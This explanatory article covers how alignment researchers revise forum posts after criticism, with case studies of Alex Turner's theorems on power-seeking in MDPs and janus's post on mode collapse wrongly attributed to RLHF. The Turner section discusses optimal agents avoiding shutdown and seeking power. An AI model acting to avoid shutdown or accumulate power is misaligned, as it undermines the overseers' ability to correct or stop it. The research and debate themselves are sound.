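# How alignment researchers correct their LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts after criticism

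## What an author can do to a published forum post

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. They publish much of their work as posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two public websites where readers can comment. Authors can change their posts without going through a journal editor. If a commenter shows that a claim is wrong, the author can rewrite the sentence, add a warning, change the title, take the post down, publish a better one or leave everything as it is. Later readers can easily notice some of these choices but have almost no way to detect others.

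### Two forums, one database

LessWrong began in 2009, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, moved there from a group blog. The LessWrong team explains in the site's FAQ that its stated subject is human reasoning, but it has so much on AI partly because Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and brought readers who cared about both. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. Users with more karma cast heavier votes, and high karma keeps a post on the front page for longer. Each week the moderators also choose about three posts to "curate" and email them to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

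The Alignment Forum is smaller and stricter than LessWrong. The LessWrong team launched it in 2018 for established researchers. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) laid out its terms, which have changed little since. Every post or comment on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong too, but a LessWrong post or comment appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member promotes it. On LessWrong, a post that appears on both sites has two karma scores, one from everybody and one from Alignment Forum members. The forum had only 50 to 100 members in 2021, by the count in the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, though several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts by then.

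LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a database, so an author's edit to a post appears on both sites. But if someone who isn't an Alignment Forum member objects in a comment, the comment appears only on LessWrong unless a member promotes it.

The forum's founders hoped it would do some of the work of journals, with instant publication and votes in place of peer review, and would become the field's archive. Journal editors can issue corrections, but on the forums correcting a post is almost entirely up to its author.

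### Edits inside the text

The least visible option is a silent edit, in which the author changes the post without noting the change in the text. A first-time reader has no reason to suspect that the wording was ever different. The post keeps its karma, including upvotes given to the earlier version, and its comments, some of which may now criticize a sentence that is no longer there.

As far as the site's documentation shows, earlier versions of a post are only partly public. According to the developers' guide to Forum Magnum, LessWrong's public codebase, the editor syncs long text fields with a table of revisions, so the site stores old text, but it doesn't necessarily show that text to visitors. The developers first built a public history for Yudkowsky's essays, when MIRI published new editions of two books that reprint them. A small icon beside the date opened a list of past versions,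 and the site flagged comments written on an older one. The developers planned to extend this to every author, but an edit would appear in the history only if the author ticked an option for significant changes. A "major" update would mark existing comments as outdated, a "minor" one would add information without doing that, and a "patch" would cover typos.

Under that design, if an author edits a post without ticking a box, the page shows no sign of the change, even though the old text is still in the database. The FAQ mentions stored revisions only as a way to recover lost drafts, which writers have to ask the team to help with.

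After a silent edit, often the only public trace of the original error is a comment that happened to quote it. One reader of the LessWrong FAQ complained about a garbled sentence containing the words "you will mention of Eliezer not infrequently". That sentence is now grammatical and the FAQ doesn't note the change, so the reader's quotation is the only visible evidence of the mistake. Another reader reported a word missing from the FAQ's opening sentence, and it is still missing. Silent edits also happen to theorems, where losing the original matters more than it does with typos.

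An author with more than 50 karma can delete comments on their own personal posts, and one with more than 2,000 can also delete comments on their own front-page posts. The author can leave a public notice of the deletion or remove a whole thread without one. The site sends the deleted comment back to the person who wrote it and lists deletions in a public moderation log, but few first-time readers will think to check it.

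An inline edit is a marked change in the body of the post, usually with the word "edit" and a date. In 2018, the LessWrong user quanticle edited a comment this way, adding a line that began "Edit (2018-08-22)" to report something learned since writing it. Readers can compare the old and new claims if the author leaves the old sentence in place, perhaps with a line through it, but they have to guess what changed if the author deletes it and only notes the date. Some readers of long posts stop before they reach the edited paragraph and miss the change.

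### Notes at the top

Many posts on both forums open with an epistemic status, a line in which the author says how confident they are and why. It might be "speculative", "I work on this professionally", or a sentence about how long the author spent on the question.

Labelling posts by whether the author still believes them began as a way of dealing with old mistakes. In *Epistemic State*, the blogger muflax (2011) explained that the labels on his site showed whether he still believed what he had written. He did not want to discard texts whenever he changed his mind, but he worried that readers would take an unlabelled one as his current view. The labels ran from "strongly believed" to "not believed", with others for fiction and for pages that made no claims.

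The essayist Gwern then replaced muflax's labels with a graded list of probability words that US intelligence analysts use. After him, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander switched to free text, which he used mostly as a disclaimer on his wilder speculations. This history also comes from quanticle, in the comments under a proposal by a LessWrong developer, Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*. Raemon wanted to give every post an optional field with a few fixed choices: exploratory, my best guess, or authoritative. Authors could also add their own words.

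The commenters disagreed about whether free text was the problem. Quanticle thought free text had allowed the status to become a place for jokes, and that fixed categories would let readers compare and filter posts. Vladimir Nesov compared fixed categories to a multiple-choice test on which every answer is slightly wrong. Raemon wanted to help writers who think better when they write boldly. A separate line about confidence spares them from hedging every sentence.

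By 2018, authors were mostly writing this label on the day of publication, though muflax had designed it for looking back. A status written at publication shows how sure the author was before anyone had objected. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't correct any false claims in the post, and an author who opens with "exploratory" has not conceded any particular point. A status added after criticism shows how an argument came out. To be useful, it needs a date, the claim in question and some indication of what the author still believes.

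If an author adds a caveat without dating it, readers can't tell it from one that was in the original post. "I'm not very confident in this", at the top of a five-year-old post, may have been there from the start, or the author may have added it after a long argument in the comments.

A header note, which is added to the top of a post after publication to qualify or correct it, avoids this ambiguity. Pattern, another commenter on Raemon's proposal, distinguished such updates from statuses and listed some occasions for them: a prediction has come true or failed, an expert has given an opinion, the author has discovered that the idea already had a name, or the author has since written something better. Some authors add notes years later, when they revisit their work because of LessWrong's annual review, a vote on older posts.

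The main advantage of a header note is its position. Readers who open the post see the warning before the claim, and those who only hover over the title on LessWrong may see it too, because the site displays an excerpt. One of Raemon's commenters disliked opening with a status because it used up excerpt space that might have persuaded people to read on, but the same placement helps a correction. The original text stays underneath, so readers can also judge whether the author has conceded enough.

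### New titles and retractions

An author can also change the title, which is visible even to people who see the post only in a list. A new title leaves no more trace than any other silent edit, so authors who want readers to notice the change tend to add a note.

A retraction is an author's public statement that they no longer stand by a claim, a comment or a whole post. LessWrong has long had a button for retracting comments, which strikes through the entire text but leaves it readable. Regular users read the strikethrough as "I, the author, no longer endorse this". On the older version of the site, pressing the button again deleted the comment unless somebody had already replied. The Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site that runs on the same code, later added the same feature and let users undo a retraction. The button can't retract part of a comment, so an author who wants to withdraw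 one sentence has to edit the comment by hand.

Posts have no retract button. An author can edit a post or return it to draft, so people who want to retract one typically put "retracted" in the title and an explanation at the top.

*[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) appeared in April 2022, after a week of striking results from AI laboratories. Its author thought that human-level AI might be only a few years away, and urged the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, to sound the alarm. Commenters objected that the post contained no plan and that a botched alarm could lead to hasty policy. After reading the comments, the author added "[RETRACTED]" to the title and a note dated 10 April to the post. In the note, the author apologises, calls the post "rash and ill-conceived" and withdraws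 the call to pull the alarm, but still stands by the probabilities for roughly human-level AI.

The title and note convey much more than a strikethrough could. A first-time reader learns from the title that the author has withdrawn something, learns from the note what it was, and can still read the old argument. One commenter congratulated the author on managing the retraction. Three years later, another wrote that the post had been right and the pushback wrong, but the title still begins with "[RETRACTED]".

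### Withdrawal and replacement

Returning a post to draft is the most drastic choice. The author keeps the text, but anyone who follows an old link finds no post and no explanation. The discussion disappears too, including any criticism that prompted the withdrawal. On the Effective Altruism Forum, an author can do this but cannot delete a post outright. In rare cases, LessWrong's moderators also return a post to draft because they decide the site cannot display it. They have discussed a milder alternative, an "unlisted" post that people could still reach through a link and continue to discuss.

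An author can also publish a follow-up post that corrects or replaces the earlier one. The new post is highly visible on the day it appears and gives the author room to explain the error fully. But it has a new address and starts with no karma or comments, and the original stays unchanged unless the author edits it to add a link.

The forum software automatically lists, beneath a post, other posts and comments that link to it, each with its karma. A follow-up that links to the original should therefore appear there. Under the LessWrong FAQ, the list has dozens of entries, with the highest karma first, so a correction that few people voted for would be far down, and nothing would distinguish it from a passing mention.

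### A list of mistakes on the author's own site

Some authors keep a public list of their errors elsewhere. Scott Alexander, many of whose essays also appear on LessWrong, has a page on his blog called *Mistakes*, whose numbering had reached 57 by December 2023. He generally includes an error only if he was fundamentally wrong about a major part of a post and somebody convinced him of it. He leaves out spelling errors and failed predictions, though he makes occasional exceptions. One entry concerns a drug that he had given a 60 per cent chance of working against COVID. It didn't work, and he writes that giving 60-40 odds on something false isn't exactly a mistake but seems worth acknowledging.

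In entry 51, dated 8 October 2022, Alexander retracts his claim to have won a three-year bet about AI progress. The bet depended on whether AI-generated images matched their prompts. Three months in, he looked at some images, judged that enough of them matched, and published a post announcing that he had won. Edwin Chen then asked many more people, who on average did not think enough of the images matched. The bet stayed open, and Alexander says in the entry that he will keep watching AI progress for the rest of the three years.

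A list like this helps readers decide how far to trust the author in general, but it is much less useful to someone who follows a link to one post, because they have to know the list exists. Alexander sometimes edits the post as well. When a LessWrong user reanalysed his data on birth order and found a more gradual effect than he had, he edited his post to link to the reanalysis. He also edited a post on California's recall election after commenters explained a strategy he had mocked. In most entries, including the one on the bet, he records no change to the original.

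The entries can also be corrected. In June 2022 Alexander apologised on the page for mischaracterising the views of Michael Shellenberger, a candidate for governor of California, who had objected to his description. A year later, after reading Shellenberger's book, Alexander decided that his first description had been accurate. He left the apology up and added a dated update withdrawing it.

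## A post on power-seeking theorems, rewritten and later disclaimed by its author

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher then at Oregon State University, has tried most of these options on a single post, now titled *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019). In the three and a half years after publishing it in December 2019, he amended it, explained the amendment elsewhere, rewrote the text, replaced its main technical term and later restored the original, added a dated note halfway down, and finally put a warning at the top that the post would probably harm readers' intuitions.

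### What Turner set out to prove

The post is about an old argument for worrying about advanced AI. In 2008 the researcher Steve Omohundro suggested that very capable AI systems might try to gain power whatever their goals, because power helps with almost any goal. A system built to make paperclips and one built to make people look happy could both use more computers, and neither could do its job if it were switched off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that the same intermediate steps are useful for different final goals. The argument was informal, and some well-known AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, thought it wrongly attributed human instincts to machines. Turner wanted to state it mathematically.

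Turner worked with Markov decision processes, the MDPs of the title. An MDP is a simple model of decision-making, with a set of states (finite in his work) and actions that move an agent from one state to another. The next state depends only on the current one and the chosen action. In Pac-Man, a state is everything on the game screen. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.5, a reward one turn away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two turns away counts a quarter as much. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible.

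Turner took power to mean the ability to achieve goals in general. He measured a state's power by how well a perfect agent could do from that state, averaged over random goals. He wrote this measure as POWER, in capitals, to distinguish it from the everyday word. In the simplest case, each state gets its own random reward, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely.

In his first example, an agent chooses between eating candy, eating a chocolate bar and hugging a friend, and keeps that choice forever. A perfect agent always picks the option with the highest reward, so its average reward is the expected maximum of three random numbers. The chance that n such numbers all fall below x is xⁿ, so their expected maximum is n/(n+1). This is 3/4 for three options, 2/3 for two and 1/2 for one, and it approaches 1 as the number of options grows.

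The formal definition is in the accompanying paper. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define it as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × (V(s, γ) − E[X]).

Here V is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent gets from state s, averaged over reward functions, and E[X] is the average reward of a single state. Subtracting E[X] removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it gets whatever it does. The factor in front rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

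Turner then adds a delay to the example. The agent can take the candy at once and keep it, or wait one turn and choose between the chocolate and the hug. Taking the candy leaves one option and a POWER of 1/2, while waiting leaves two options and a POWER of 2/3, so in Turner's terms waiting "seeks POWER". An agent that cares only about its next reward compares the candy with the reward for the waiting state itself, and each is higher for half of reward functions. An agent that cares a great deal about the future looks for the best of the three final states. Waiting gives access to two of them, so it is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions.

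Turner counts an action as convergently instrumental if it is optimal for more reward functions than the alternative. In one of the paper's environments, the agent can settle in any of eleven states, one of which represents shutdown. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so a sufficiently farsighted agent avoids shutdown under ten out of every eleven reward functions.

### The claim without conditions

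Turner's first version made a stronger claim. By his own account a year later, he had claimed unconditionally that "optimal policies tend to seek power", partly because he had misinterpreted one of his results. The alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out the mistake, and he quickly amended the post and published a separate explanation.

The post no longer shows that amendment, because the later rewrite replaced the amended text. The title still shows a little of the history. Shah's newsletter on alignment research referred to the post by a title that described seeking power as "Provably Instrumentally Convergent". A later version of the title added "Often" before "Provably", and "Often" has stayed through every change since.

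Some of the correction also took place in the comments, where one reader thought that POWER and instrumental convergence were nearly the same thing and compared them to a tournament player's average result and number of first places. Turner agreed that this was roughly right but said that neither implies the other. He added that readers commonly took his results to mean that agents tend to seek states with more power, which he thought was usually but not always true.

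He was more open about a removal from another post that extended the theorems. It had included proof sketches for more general kinds of reward. When he came to think that the real theorems would look different, he removed the sketches and said so in a notice at the top. Readers therefore know what kind of material is missing, but they can't see the sketches themselves.

### The rewrite of December 2020

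LessWrong's annual review prompted Turner to revise the post a year after publishing it. He had since spent several hundred hours on the theorems and the paper, and he restructured and rewrote much of the post to reflect that work. He announced the new version in a short separate post and asked people to comment on the original. In a comment on the original post, he reviewed his own work and included a log of the main changes.

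A reader who wants to know what changed has to find that comment. The only sign of revision in the body of the rewritten post is in the acknowledgements, which thank separate groups of people for feedback on "version 1" and "version 2".

Turner has replaced the unconditional claim with two conditional ones. The first requires that the agent care enough about the future and that its two possible actions lead to separate sets of final states. The action that leads to more final states is then optimal for more reward functions, and it also seeks POWER. The second holds at any discount rate but has a stricter condition on the environment. The future that one action opens up must contain a copy of everything the other offers, plus something extra.

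He also warns readers to be careful in applying the first result, because whether an action keeps options open depends on what else the agent can do. Someone who has to reach a random point on Earth as fast as possible will usually start by driving to the nearest airport, which is useful for almost any destination. The drive isn't useful to someone who owns a private jet that can fly anywhere from where they are.

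Some of the older comments discuss text that the rewrite removed. The LessWrong user ESRogs had quoted a rule from an earlier version, that a move contributing more than twice the power of another is more likely to be optimal, and asked where the "twice" came from. Turner explained it with a city whose residents each pay between 50 cents and a dollar in tax. If the western half pays $99 and the eastern half pays $1, many more people must live in the west. ESRogs replied that he would have liked the text to note that the step was complicated and say where to find the proof. The rule is no longer in the post, and Turner has since used the site's retract button on his explanation, without giving a reason. In the new version he often cites the relevant lemma or theorem beside a claim.

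ESRogs also objected to a sentence that said the agent's control came from the chocolate and the hug. He argued that it came from waiting, since the agent has no control left once it has chosen. Turner said he would rephrase the sentence, and he now writes that the POWER comes from the ability to wait. Readers can trace this edit only because ESRogs quoted the old sentence.

Turner accepted one criticism without changing the post. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reviewed it for the same annual review and thought its notion of power was basically correct, but he objected to its model. In an MDP of this kind, each state of the world has no parts, which makes it hard to describe resources or several agents competing for them. Wentworth suggested a model with more structure. In a strategy game, for instance, a few resource counts determine most of what a player can do later, and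 anybody who wants to influence the distant future will compete for them. Turner agreed, and compared his theorems to results in algebra that are useful only to somebody who already knows certain facts about the object being studied.

### A change of term, and back again

The other main entry in Turner's log is about terminology. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked him what was converging in "instrumental convergence", since an optimal policy doesn't approach anything over time. Turner agreed. He considered "instrumentally robust" but thought people might misread it, so he chose "robustly instrumental", meaning that an action is useful for many different goals. He changed the title and the text and proposed that the whole field switch too, though he admitted that the old term was familiar and even had its own Wikipedia page.

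The field didn't adopt Turner's new terms, and he eventually restored the old vocabulary. He chose "convergently instrumental" over "instrumentally convergent" because the usefulness converges, not the agent. He explained this in a comment that included the full terminology section he had just deleted from the post. This is his most transparent edit, since a reader can see the old text, the date of the comment and the reason for the change.

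It did leave the post's terminology inconsistent with that of the paper it summarises. In the sixth version, which Turner tells readers of the post to consult, he and his colleagues use "robustly instrumental" throughout and recommend renaming the thesis. Critch and Shah, who both criticised the post, co-wrote that version.

### A counterexample with the wrong number

After Kosoy and Shah found the error, Turner wondered whether the unconditional claim might still be true for some other reason. His rewrite uses a small environment with six states to show that it is false.

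The agent starts in state 1. It can go up to state 2 and stay there forever, or go right to state 3, move on to state 4, and finally choose between states 5 and 6. Turner argues that any reasonable definition must give state 3 more power than state 2, because only state 3 leaves the agent a choice. He sets the discount rate at 0.12 and uses a reward distribution in which the chance of a reward below x is x², which makes high rewards more common than low ones. Turner says going up is then optimal for about 91% of reward functions, "the vast majority", even though it gives up power.

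The formula that he prints with this example gives a much smaller share, about 51%. Going up earns the reward of state 2, which can be written R2. On the same scale, going right earns

y = 0.88 × R3 + 0.1056 × R4 + 0.0144 × (the larger of R5 and R6).

Because the chance of a reward below y is y², state 2 beats the right-hand path with probability 1 − y². The average of y² is about 0.491, so the overall probability is about 0.509. Changing the later part of the path could not bring this near 91%. Even if every state after state 3 were worth nothing, y would be 0.88 × R3 and going up would win only about 61% of the time.

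Turner's explanation for the effect is sound. A single draw from this distribution is often very high, but an average of several draws seldom is, and going right amounts to taking an average. At a discount rate of 0.12, however, state 3 alone carries 88% of the weight, so there is very little averaging and the agent is more or less comparing two random rewards from the same distribution. With evenly spread rewards, going up has a 49.8% chance of being optimal in the same environment, so the special distribution raises that chance by only about one percentage point.

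The sixth version of the paper has the same number. Turner and colleagues write "≈ .91" in a caption without showing a calculation, and their proof of the theorem only refers to the diagram above that caption. The theorem is only that seeking more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal, so 51% is enough for it to hold. But the number wrongly suggests that the exception is dramatic. It was still in the post in November 2024, and none of the comments questioned it.

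### The note of July 2021

Turner's theorems originally assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution (IID). He acknowledged in the post that realistic tasks don't satisfy this assumption, and by the summer of 2021 he had found a way to drop it.

The new argument rearranges rewards. If the candy is best under a reward function, swapping the rewards of the candy and the chocolate gives a function under which waiting is best. Each function under which the candy is best can be paired with a different one in this way, and waiting is also best under functions that give the hug the highest reward. So for any reward function, waiting is best under at least half of its rearrangements, whichever distribution the rewards came from.

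In a note dated 21 July 2021, directly under the paragraph on the IID assumption, Turner says that the theorems no longer need the assumption, links to the post where he explains why, and adds that the older post describes version 6 of the paper. The note is clear and well placed, but it is easy to miss for a reader who skips to the end, where Turner's list of open problems still includes the claim that the results "don't say anything about non-IID reward".

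### Ofer's objections

None of these changes satisfied a commenter called Ofer, who had first complained before the rewrite. Another user had praised Turner for making instrumental convergence rigorous enough to withstand outside scrutiny. Ofer replied that he understood instrumental convergence very well but had not understood the paper after spending hours on it, and later said the same of the post. Turner answered that most readers had understood the important parts and that he had already rewritten the paper dramatically, and he offered to send Ofer a draft of the new post.

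Ofer commented again in 2021, under the post that announced the more general theorems. By then he had probably spent more than 40 hours on the paper, whose seventh version had come out on 1 June. Turner and his co-authors wrote in the abstract that one should expect optimal policies to seek power in certain environments. Ofer objected that they never gave a reasonably simple description of those environments or explained why proving things about them was useful. He thought nobody should use the paper for outreach or cite it as formal proof of a core argument about AI risk, and he believed one influential critic had already taken an earlier version for such a proof.

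Turner strongly disagreed with nearly all of this. He wrote that the advice had been good a year earlier, when the paper was very different, but that he had since hedged his claims more carefully than most authors do. "At some point, you're hedging too much," he told Ofer, and said he would add no more caveats unless somebody showed him a specific, blatant oversight.

The paper's claims had become more cautious. The second version, as Ofer quoted it, had a theorem establishing that farsighted optimal agents "will usually acquire resources". In the sixth, Turner and colleagues say only that they "believe" such agents tend to accumulate resources, and in the seventh they present this as a conjecture. They also caution in the sixth version that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the results do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. Turner said he had also made the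 point about learned policies in the seventh version's introduction. The title remained *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, almost word for word the claim he had withdrawn from the post, and Ofer thought it could still mislead people.

Ofer then offered counterexamples. In one, the states form a row, and the agent can stay in its current state or move to the next, but never go back. The last state represents shutdown. Staying in the first state keeps every option open and so seeks the most POWER. But with five states, the first has the highest reward only one time in five, so a farsighted agent will usually move on. Ofer wanted to know which condition this example violated, because he couldn't tell from the paper. He did not claim that it refuted a theorem.

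Turner first answered that the example supported him, since most agents on the street stop before the last state and so avoid shutdown. When pressed, he said the theorem requires the two actions to lead to separate sets of final states. On the one-way street they don't, because an agent that stays can still go anywhere that an agent that moves on can. He conceded that the paper did not state this condition and that "this needs to be fixed", and blamed the page limit. The rewritten post was better on this point than the paper, since Turner had included the condition in his summary of the theorem and used the airport example to warn readers about it.

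The condition was easy to miss even for Shah, one of the paper's authors. When he drafted a summary of the new result for his newsletter, he excluded only actions that leave the agent where it is. Ofer pointed out that longer loops cause the same problem. Shah worked through the objection, produced a counterexample of his own, and changed the summary to say that the two actions must lead to separate parts of the environment.

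They made less progress on an example involving a vase. Turner had suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase in a room, because breaking it destroys options. Ofer objected using Turner's own method. Swapping "broken" and "intact" in any reward function that favours an intact vase produces one that favours a broken vase. There are as many of one kind as of the other, and the remaining reward functions don't depend on the vase, so Ofer saw no general tendency to protect it. Turner first called part of this factually wrong. After Ofer spelled out the swap, Turner wrote "Gotcha", said he had underspecified the claim, and narrowed it to say that most agents will not break the vase immediately. Ofer answered that the same swap defeated the narrower claim too. Turner posted a diagram and said that Ofer was applying the swap too loosely, because it does not carry over to every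 discount rate. Ofer didn't understand the diagram, and the exchange ended without either persuading the other.

Turner left another of the objections unanswered in that thread. Ofer imagined a Pac-Man game in which at least one ghost always moves at random. The theorem about final states requires a precise match between the outcomes of the two actions. A move that ends the game at once always leads to one particular final screen, but an agent that plays on can't be certain of reaching any particular one, because the screen includes the ghosts' positions. The match therefore fails, and the theorem doesn't apply to this version of the game. Ofer asked for an example of an environment with randomness at every step where the main claim did apply. Turner's post still says in general terms that his results cover environments with randomness. They do in principle, but Ofer doubted that such an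 environment would often meet the conditions.

Another participant defended the paper but agreed with Ofer that he knew of no formal statement of the set of environments. He thought one was fairly easy to give, and he gave one. At one point Ofer's main comment disappeared from the Alignment Forum but stayed on LessWrong, and he asked publicly who had removed it and why. One of the people who had replied to him apologised, explaining that they thought they had moved the comment to the Alignment Forum by accident and were trying to undo it.

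### The warning at the top

On 16 May 2023 Turner added a header note calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thinks it gives a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. He expects it to harm the intuitions of readers who haven't absorbed another of his posts, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which is the one he wants people to read if they read only one of his alignment posts. He also links to newer work that drops the assumption of optimal policies.

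A longer version of the note, on the 2021 post about the general theorems, contains more of the reasoning. During training, a reward is usually just a signal that a learning algorithm uses to adjust a neural network. Those adjustments determine how the network behaves, but they need not give it the reward as its goal, and they will hardly ever make it optimal. A theorem about what optimal agents would do for most reward functions is therefore a poor guide to what trained systems will do.

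Turner had changed his mind about the importance of a limitation he had already disclosed. Unlike in 2019, nobody had found a new mistake in the proofs. In the rewritten post, he lists the fact that learned policies are rarely optimal among the open problems, but argues that the results matter anyway. He writes that if you had formal reasons to believe that typing random strings would usually blow up your computer and kill you, you wouldn't carry on typing your thesis just because it isn't random. By 2023 he no longer found the theorems this instructive, but the post still contains the analogy, along with a passage near the end in which he suspects that power-seeking is what makes capable, goal-directed systems dangerous by default.

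A reader who starts at the top will see that the note conflicts with the text below it and that the note is newer. Turner also announced the note in a comment and said he would add it to the other relevant posts in the series. One of these, the post from which he had removed the proof sketches, has an older notice recommending the rewritten post as a replacement, so readers who follow that advice arrive at the 2023 warning.

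Turner doesn't address other people's objections in the note. He doesn't mention Ofer's complaint about the conditions, and his verdict that the technical claims are correct is too generous about the 91% figure. He also doesn't respond to another reader, who had pointed out that the same theorems could support a comforting conclusion. If optimal agents tend to keep their options open, one could say that they tend to avoid irreversible changes, which sounds good for safety. The reader expected people with different views on alignment to draw different lessons from the theorems.

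Turner replied that an agent may keep its options open at first but eventually uses them all up, as a traveller through a branching tree ends at a single leaf. He agreed that people should not update their views too much on the theorems, but for other reasons, such as the theorems' focus on optimal policies. The reader proposed a tree with one branch that the agent could travel in both directions, and expected that branch to be the most popular. Turner had not answered by November 2024.

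## A post on "mode collapse" whose title named the wrong cause

Turner's rewrite replaced much of the text that his critics had read, whereas the researcher who writes as janus changed little in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post came out of work at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and appeared on both forums on 8 November 2022. Its original title ended with "due to RLHF", which named the wrong cause. Eleven days later janus shortened the title, put a correction at the top and left the rest of the post alone.

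### What janus observed

Developers first train a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 only to predict the next word of ordinary text. Given a prompt, this base model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions.

One way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

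Mode collapse is a loss of variety in a model's output. janus took the term from an older kind of generative network, which often has this problem, and used it for "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns". *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern's website, gives examples that ordinary users may recognise, such as prose that sounds alike and chatbots whose poems always rhyme.

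In the clearest demonstration, janus asked two OpenAI models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, strongly favoured 97. Across other prompts, its top choice usually had between 10% and 70% of the probability, compared with about 1% if all 101 numbers were equally likely.

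janus wondered whether the model was only imitating a person who names the first number that comes to mind, and so tried prompts in which a fair die supplied the number. The results were still lopsided. A commenter who repeated a die test found that text-davinci-002 gave more than 73% of the probability to a six, which a fair die rolls about 17% of the time. janus did find one prompt that restored most of the variety, a simulated session in the programming language Python.

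The numbers mattered to janus because it seemed unlikely that anyone had directly rewarded a model for choosing 97. Something about the training appeared to narrow the model's output even where its trainers had no reason to want it narrowed.

### Where the wrong cause came from

OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus learned this from "multiple credible sources", whom the correction doesn't name.

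The mistake was easy to make. OpenAI had published a paper on using RLHF to produce a family of models called InstructGPT, and its documentation listed text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model, so many people concluded that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF. But OpenAI had also added a side note to a blog post, saying that the InstructGPT models it offered to customers used a "similar but slightly different training method" and that it would describe the method later. janus found the side note only on the day of the correction.

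janus couldn't remember exactly how the belief had become an unquestioned assumption. One possible reason was that janus had talked for months to dozens of people about the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and had perhaps taken silence from people who seemed well informed as confirmation. The post thanks people at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for useful discussions. The theory also fitted the evidence well. A base model learns to match the spread of real text, while reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on whatever scores best, so a model that was suddenly very sure of itself looked like a product of reinforcement learning.

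Readers didn't catch the error either, and the early comments were full of explanations that took the title's claim for granted. One commenter, xuan, suggested that RLHF narrows a model because raters give a single score for "goodness", though people have many goals. Gwern agreed and proposed training on each rater's scores separately, so the model would learn to imitate many people. In a footnote to the correction, janus teased LessWrong for its lack of "epistemic vigilantes attacking an unsubstantiated assumption in the very title".

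A LessWrong user later accused OpenAI of lying about how it had trained its models. Another replied that OpenAI hadn't explicitly lied, but had done little as an organisation to clear up the confusion.

### A new title above an old text

janus put the correction at the top of the post, announced it in a comment underneath, and repeated most of the header note in a follow-up post, published on 19 November "for a signal boost". The follow-up had "text-davinci-002 not RLHF" in its title, so people could learn the main point from a list of new posts. It drew much less attention than the original, with 71 karma against 295 in later listings. Conjecture's copy of the post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, also carries the correction.

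In an unusually frank header note, janus apologises for helping to spread a "misinformation cascade", explains how the error arose, and sets out what was publicly known about the real training method. The text itself is uncorrected, so janus tells readers to mentally substitute "mystery method" wherever the post gives RLHF as the training method of text-davinci-002. According to janus, the error affects little besides the title.

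The note is undated, though, and refers only to something janus found "just today", so readers have to look up the follow-up post to learn when the correction was made.

Ben Pace, who had curated the post for LessWrong, took the error more seriously than janus did. He had commented that its examples pointed clearly to a change in how models behave after RLHF. He later edited the comment to say that this had turned out not to be true of RLHF and that he probably wouldn't have curated the post had he known, although he still found it interesting.

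There are good reasons to leave the body of a post unchanged. The observations were about how text-davinci-002 behaved, so they hold however it was trained. The comments also still match the text they respond to, while those under Turner's post no longer do. In November 2022 janus couldn't have written an accurate replacement, because nobody outside OpenAI seemed to know what the mystery method was. A silent rewrite would also have hidden a good example of how a group of well-informed people can share a false belief.

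But the uncorrected text can mislead anyone who skips the header. The summary still describes "GPT models like text-davinci-002 that have undergone RLHF training". The section on random numbers ends with the question of why RLHF made the model so much more biased, which repeats the mistake corrected in the header.

The substitution rule also does not cover an argument that depended on the error. janus had noticed that if you change a few words in the middle of one of text-davinci-002's answers, the model often returns to the same ending. janus called such endings attractors, and different kinds of prompt led to different ones. The post compares this with a story the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had told janus about his time at OpenAI. Researchers there accidentally overtrained a model to produce text with positive sentiment, and its text ended up at a wedding party whatever prompt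 they gave it. janus suggested that RLHF models may first acquire many separate attractors, which merge into one with more training.

That suggestion treats the two models as an earlier and a later stage of the same process. Once text-davinci-002 turned out to have been trained differently, the comparison gave much less support to a claim about RLHF. The rule for swapping in "mystery method" doesn't fix this, because it doesn't apply to a sentence about "RLHF models" in general. A commenter had already offered a simpler explanation: text-davinci-002 aims to satisfy each request, so different requests lead to different endings, while a crude measure of positive sentiment gives weddings a high score however the story began.

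janus could have kept the old words and still protected skimmers, by striking through "RLHF" in the summary and adding a dated line beneath the paragraph on merging attractors. Both edits would have taken minutes.

janus left another criticism out of the post altogether. The first example in the body is the question "are bugs real?", to which text-davinci-002 is supposed to reply, almost every time, that there is no one answer. A commenter checked the probabilities and found that the model began that kind of answer only about 36% of the time. It was slightly more likely to start with "Yes". A second commenter got the same figure and asked janus to add it, because the post had led them to expect something like 90%. The first commenter thought the example misleading but not critical to the argument. The figure is still missing from the body, so readers have to find it in the comments.

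### What OpenAI had actually done

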